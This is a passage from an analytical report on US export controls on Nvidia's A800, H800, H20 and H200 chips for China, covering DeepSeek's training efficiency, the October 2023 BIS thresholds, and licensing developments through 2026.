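DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. A GPU sends the token once to each of these servers over InfiniBand, and NVLink then distributes it to the right GPUs inside. This limit reduces traffic on the InfiniBand network, which was much slower than NVLink even on the H800. DeepSeek got about 160 GB/s in each direction from NVLink, compared with 50 GB/s from InfiniBand. An H100 cluster with the same network would have had the same reason to limit the routing, so the limit was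 not a workaround for the NVLink cut. Zhao and colleagues say that the eight 400-gigabit network cards in each server compensated for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's own H100 servers also have eight.

The most visible loss was in computing capacity. DeepSeek used 20 of each GPU's 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), or 15%, to move data, which left their tensor cores idle. Using all 20 for calculation instead would have raised computing capacity by 18%. That figure is an upper limit on DeepSeek's loss from the NVLink cut, because those SMs also managed InfiniBand traffic, and an H100 would have needed some of them for that too.

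DeepSeek's system achieved between 385 and 432 TFLOPS per GPU, depending on how one counts the arithmetic in the model's attention layers. This is 38.9% to 43.7% of the H800's 16-bit peak, about the same as the 40.8% that *Hardware Scaling Trends* found for the H100. However, DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in FP8, which runs at twice the 16-bit speed, so measuring against the 16-bit peak overstates its utilisation relative to a run that used 16 bits throughout.

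### Two readings of DeepSeek's success

The H800 may have been nearly as good as the H100 in use. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.788 million H800 hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 with the 30.84 million H100 hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. Most of this 11-fold difference comes from the design of the models. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, training takes about 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for the Llama model, nearly ten times as many. Both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so each of DeepSeek's H800s did only about 10% more arithmetic per hour than each of Meta's H100s, which is still a strong result for a chip with less than half the NVLink bandwidth.

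The other reading is that good engineering made up for a real handicap. DeepSeek's engineers needed FP8 to get that 10% lead, and Zhao and colleagues know of no earlier open large model trained in FP8. The engineers also wrote their own communication software, partly in low-level GPU instructions, and gave up tensor parallelism. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* supports this reading, crediting the model's algorithms and calling the H100 the superior chip. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money, but that remark is about access to chips in general and is weak evidence about the H800's links.

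The second reading describes the hardware more accurately, since the unoptimised mixture-of-experts models in Zhang and colleagues' tests would have lost about a quarter of their speed. But the slowdown was cheap to overcome. DeepSeek put the cost of its whole training run at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and excluding earlier research. If the H800 had made the run 35% longer, H100s at the same hourly price would have saved about $1.4 million. A company that could not match DeepSeek's software could have made up the difference by paying for more GPU time, as long as it could get the chips.

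## How the October 2023 rule ended sales of both chips

Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 for just under a year and the H800 for about seven months. On 17 October 2023, BIS announced a new version of its chip rule that covered both chips. Sales had already stopped when the text appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 25 October.

### Why BIS dropped the bandwidth test

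The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spent the year after the first rule studying how well it worked, using press reports, public comments and intelligence. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS (2023) writes that some chips the 2022 rule did not control could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did. BIS justifies the new thresholds by saying that chips below the old ones were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

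The preamble doesn't name the A800 or H800 or give any measurements, but BIS probably had mainly those two chips in mind. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that BIS removed the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. "Nearly comparable" also fits the A800, which was probably about 5% slower than the A100 in training. It is a less accurate description of the H800, whose slowdown depended heavily on the software.

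BIS could have kept the bandwidth test and lowered the threshold, for example to 300 GB/s. It doesn't explain why it didn't. A lower threshold would probably have led to another chip with slower links, and engineers can partly make up for slow links with better software. A limit on compute is harder to get around, because a customer who needs more compute has to buy more chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the press release for the rule, states that "interconnect bandwidth" is no longer a parameter. But in one reply to a comment in the rule's preamble, BIS writes that it is keeping the transfer-rate measure in ECCN 3A090. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the new 3A090 contains no such test and the measure remains only in the lower entry, 3A991.p.

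Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in the press release that the new rules would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions". The chips Nvidia had been selling complied with a published threshold, though, and CSET describes Nvidia's China chips as legally developed. In its filing to investors that day, Nvidia (2023) listed the products that now needed a licence and warned that it could not count on getting any licences. It expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand was so strong elsewhere.

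### The new test

A data-centre chip now falls under the main part of the entry, 3A090.a, if it meets either of these conditions:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a "performance density" of 5.92 or more

TPP is the score BIS used in 2022, but BIS has now clarified that the bit length is that of the inputs to a multiplication, not the result. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with non-planar transistors. The A100 and A800 share a design with an area of 826 mm², and the H100 and H800 share one of 814 mm².

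| Chip | TPP | TPP ÷ 4,800 | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 1.04 | 6.0 |
| H800 PCIe | about 12,100 | 2.5 | 14.9 |
| H800 SXM | about 15,800 | 3.3 | 19.4 |

All three exceed the first limit, and their slower links no longer make any difference.

BIS aimed the density condition at future data-centre chips. It wanted to stop customers from matching the power of a restricted chip by buying a larger number of smaller ones. If a manufacturer divided the H800 SXM's design into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, under 4,800, and the four together would do as much arithmetic as the original. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and all four would need a licence.

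The condition doesn't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600, so an H800 split into ten chips, each with a TPP of about 1,580, would not be covered. But the customer would have to connect ten chips in place of each H800 and move much more data between them, so the communication problem would return in a worse form.

The TPP and density limits are equally strict for a chip of 4,800 ÷ 5.92 = 811 mm², almost exactly the size of the H100. The TPP limit is stricter for larger chips, and the density limit is stricter for smaller ones.

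BIS also created a second tier, 3A090.b, for somewhat weaker chips. It covers chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. An exporter can notify BIS before selling one to China, and the government then has 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a licence. An A100 with 4% less compute would have passed the 2022 rule with its links unchanged, but under the 2023 rule it would have fallen into this tier, with a density of 5.8.

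### From announcement to stop

The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, although the press release gave the date as 16 November. But on 23 October, the US government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to its data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*. These included the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, a data-centre chip without NVLink. The immediate requirement did not cover the RTX 4090 gaming chip.

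BIS declined to comment on the notice, which was most likely meant to prevent stockpiling. Nvidia was trying to deliver some of its Chinese orders for 2024 before the November deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2023). BIS had already defended the short warning it gave in 2022 by writing in the preamble that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers.

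Server makers followed within days. Lenovo withdrew the A800 from sale on 26 October and the H800 on 31 October, according to Lenovo Press.

The rule requires a licence to export either chip to China, though news reports often call it a ban. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, as it did for the A100 and H100 from 2022. The 25-day notification procedure excludes data-centre chips in 3A090.a, so the A800 and H800 could be legally sold to China only with an individual licence.

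A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China also needs a licence to receive the chips anywhere else in the world, so it could not avoid the rule by having A800s sent to a subsidiary abroad. BIS extended the requirement to other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because it feared they would serve as transit points. It would normally approve licences for buyers there without a Chinese parent.

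### Orders and deliveries

Nvidia has not published the number of A800s and H800s it delivered to China. The $5 billion figure in press coverage is the value of Chinese orders that the new rule could force Nvidia to cancel, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Fortune. The same report said that Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023, so the $5 billion must have been for later delivery. The notice of 23 October came six days after the announcement and left little time to bring deliveries forward, so most of the $5 billion in chips was probably never delivered.

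If the average chip cost between $10,000 and $30,000, the orders were for roughly 170,000 to 500,000 chips. This suggests how much Chinese companies wanted to buy, but it doesn't show how many chips they received in the previous year. They had little time to accumulate H800s in particular, since Nvidia was not yet shipping them in high volumes in early May 2023.

Published training runs account for 2,752 A800s and H800s. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, and the Skywork and FLM-101B teams used 704 A800s between them. The true total must be far higher, because Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used the H800 and each runs a large cloud business.

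In November 2023, Nvidia warned that its sales to China would fall significantly, but said that demand elsewhere was strong enough to make up for the loss for the time being (Fortune, 2023).

### The chips that came after

The October 2023 rule had no bandwidth test, so Nvidia could give its next chip for China, the H20, the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink. But it had to remove most of the compute, whereas for the H800 it had mainly reduced NVLink bandwidth.

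The second tier limited how powerful a data-centre chip Nvidia could sell in China without notifying anyone. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 stays out of both tiers only if its density is below 3.2, which requires an area of at least 750 mm². Above 2,400, the density has to be below 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 mm², nearly twice the area of the H100. The H20 is close to the limit. It uses the H100's 814 mm² design with enough of it disabled to bring the TPP down to about 2,370 and the density to 2.9.

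Nvidia announced the H100's successor, the H200, in November 2023, a few weeks after H800 sales ended. The H200 initially fell under the same licence requirement as the H100.

| Chip | FP16 (dense TFLOPS) | TPP | NVLink (GB/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 SXM | about 989 | about 15,800 | 400 | 80 GB | about 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | about 2,370 | 900 | 96 GB | 4,000 |
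| H200 SXM | about 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | 141 GB | 4,800 |

A company training a model would need between six and seven H20s to match the peak compute of one H800, and faster links can't make up for that. But to generate text, the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. When it does, the H20 is up to 19% faster than the H800. The 2023 rule therefore limited training hardware much more strictly than the 2022 rule had, but did less to limit chips for running finished models.

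The H200 has the same peak compute as the H800, 2.25 times the NVLink bandwidth and 76% more memory. The extra memory also reduces the need for communication between chips, because a model can be split across fewer of them. A model of GPT-3's size, at 350 GB, fits on three H200s but needs five H800s, before counting any working data. A Chinese company that could buy H200s would therefore have a better chip than either the H800, which BIS cut off in 2023, or the H100, which it restricted in 2022.

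In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this change could shrink the gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best one available to China from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. These ratios are consistent with the H20 (TPP 2,370) and the H200 (TPP 15,800), since multiplying each chip's TPP by its ratio gives about 56,000, which would be the TPP of the leading US chip. The ratios compare peak compute and don't measure how fast a cluster trains a model.

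An H800 would also be 3.54 times behind today, because its TPP is the same as the H200's. But the gap in peak compute was zero while the H800 was on sale, and under the 2022 rule it could have stayed at zero if Nvidia had kept selling each new generation with slower links. The 2023 rule set a fixed ceiling, so the gap widened whenever Nvidia improved its unrestricted chips. The H100 had 6.7 times the peak compute of the H20, and the gap reached 23.6 times with the chips of 2025. Measured by this gap, the 2022 rule was the loosest of the three policies, even though the H200 is a better chip than anything Nvidia sold in China under that rule.

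Few H200s seem to have reached mainland China so far. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

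About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong until Beijing approved their import. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which would be only $4,000 for each chip in storage. Either the estimate is too high, or Nvidia recorded most of the sales of these chips in other quarters or had not yet recorded them.

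On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. The US licensing policy had not changed, but Beijing had been restricting imports of the H200 to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology.
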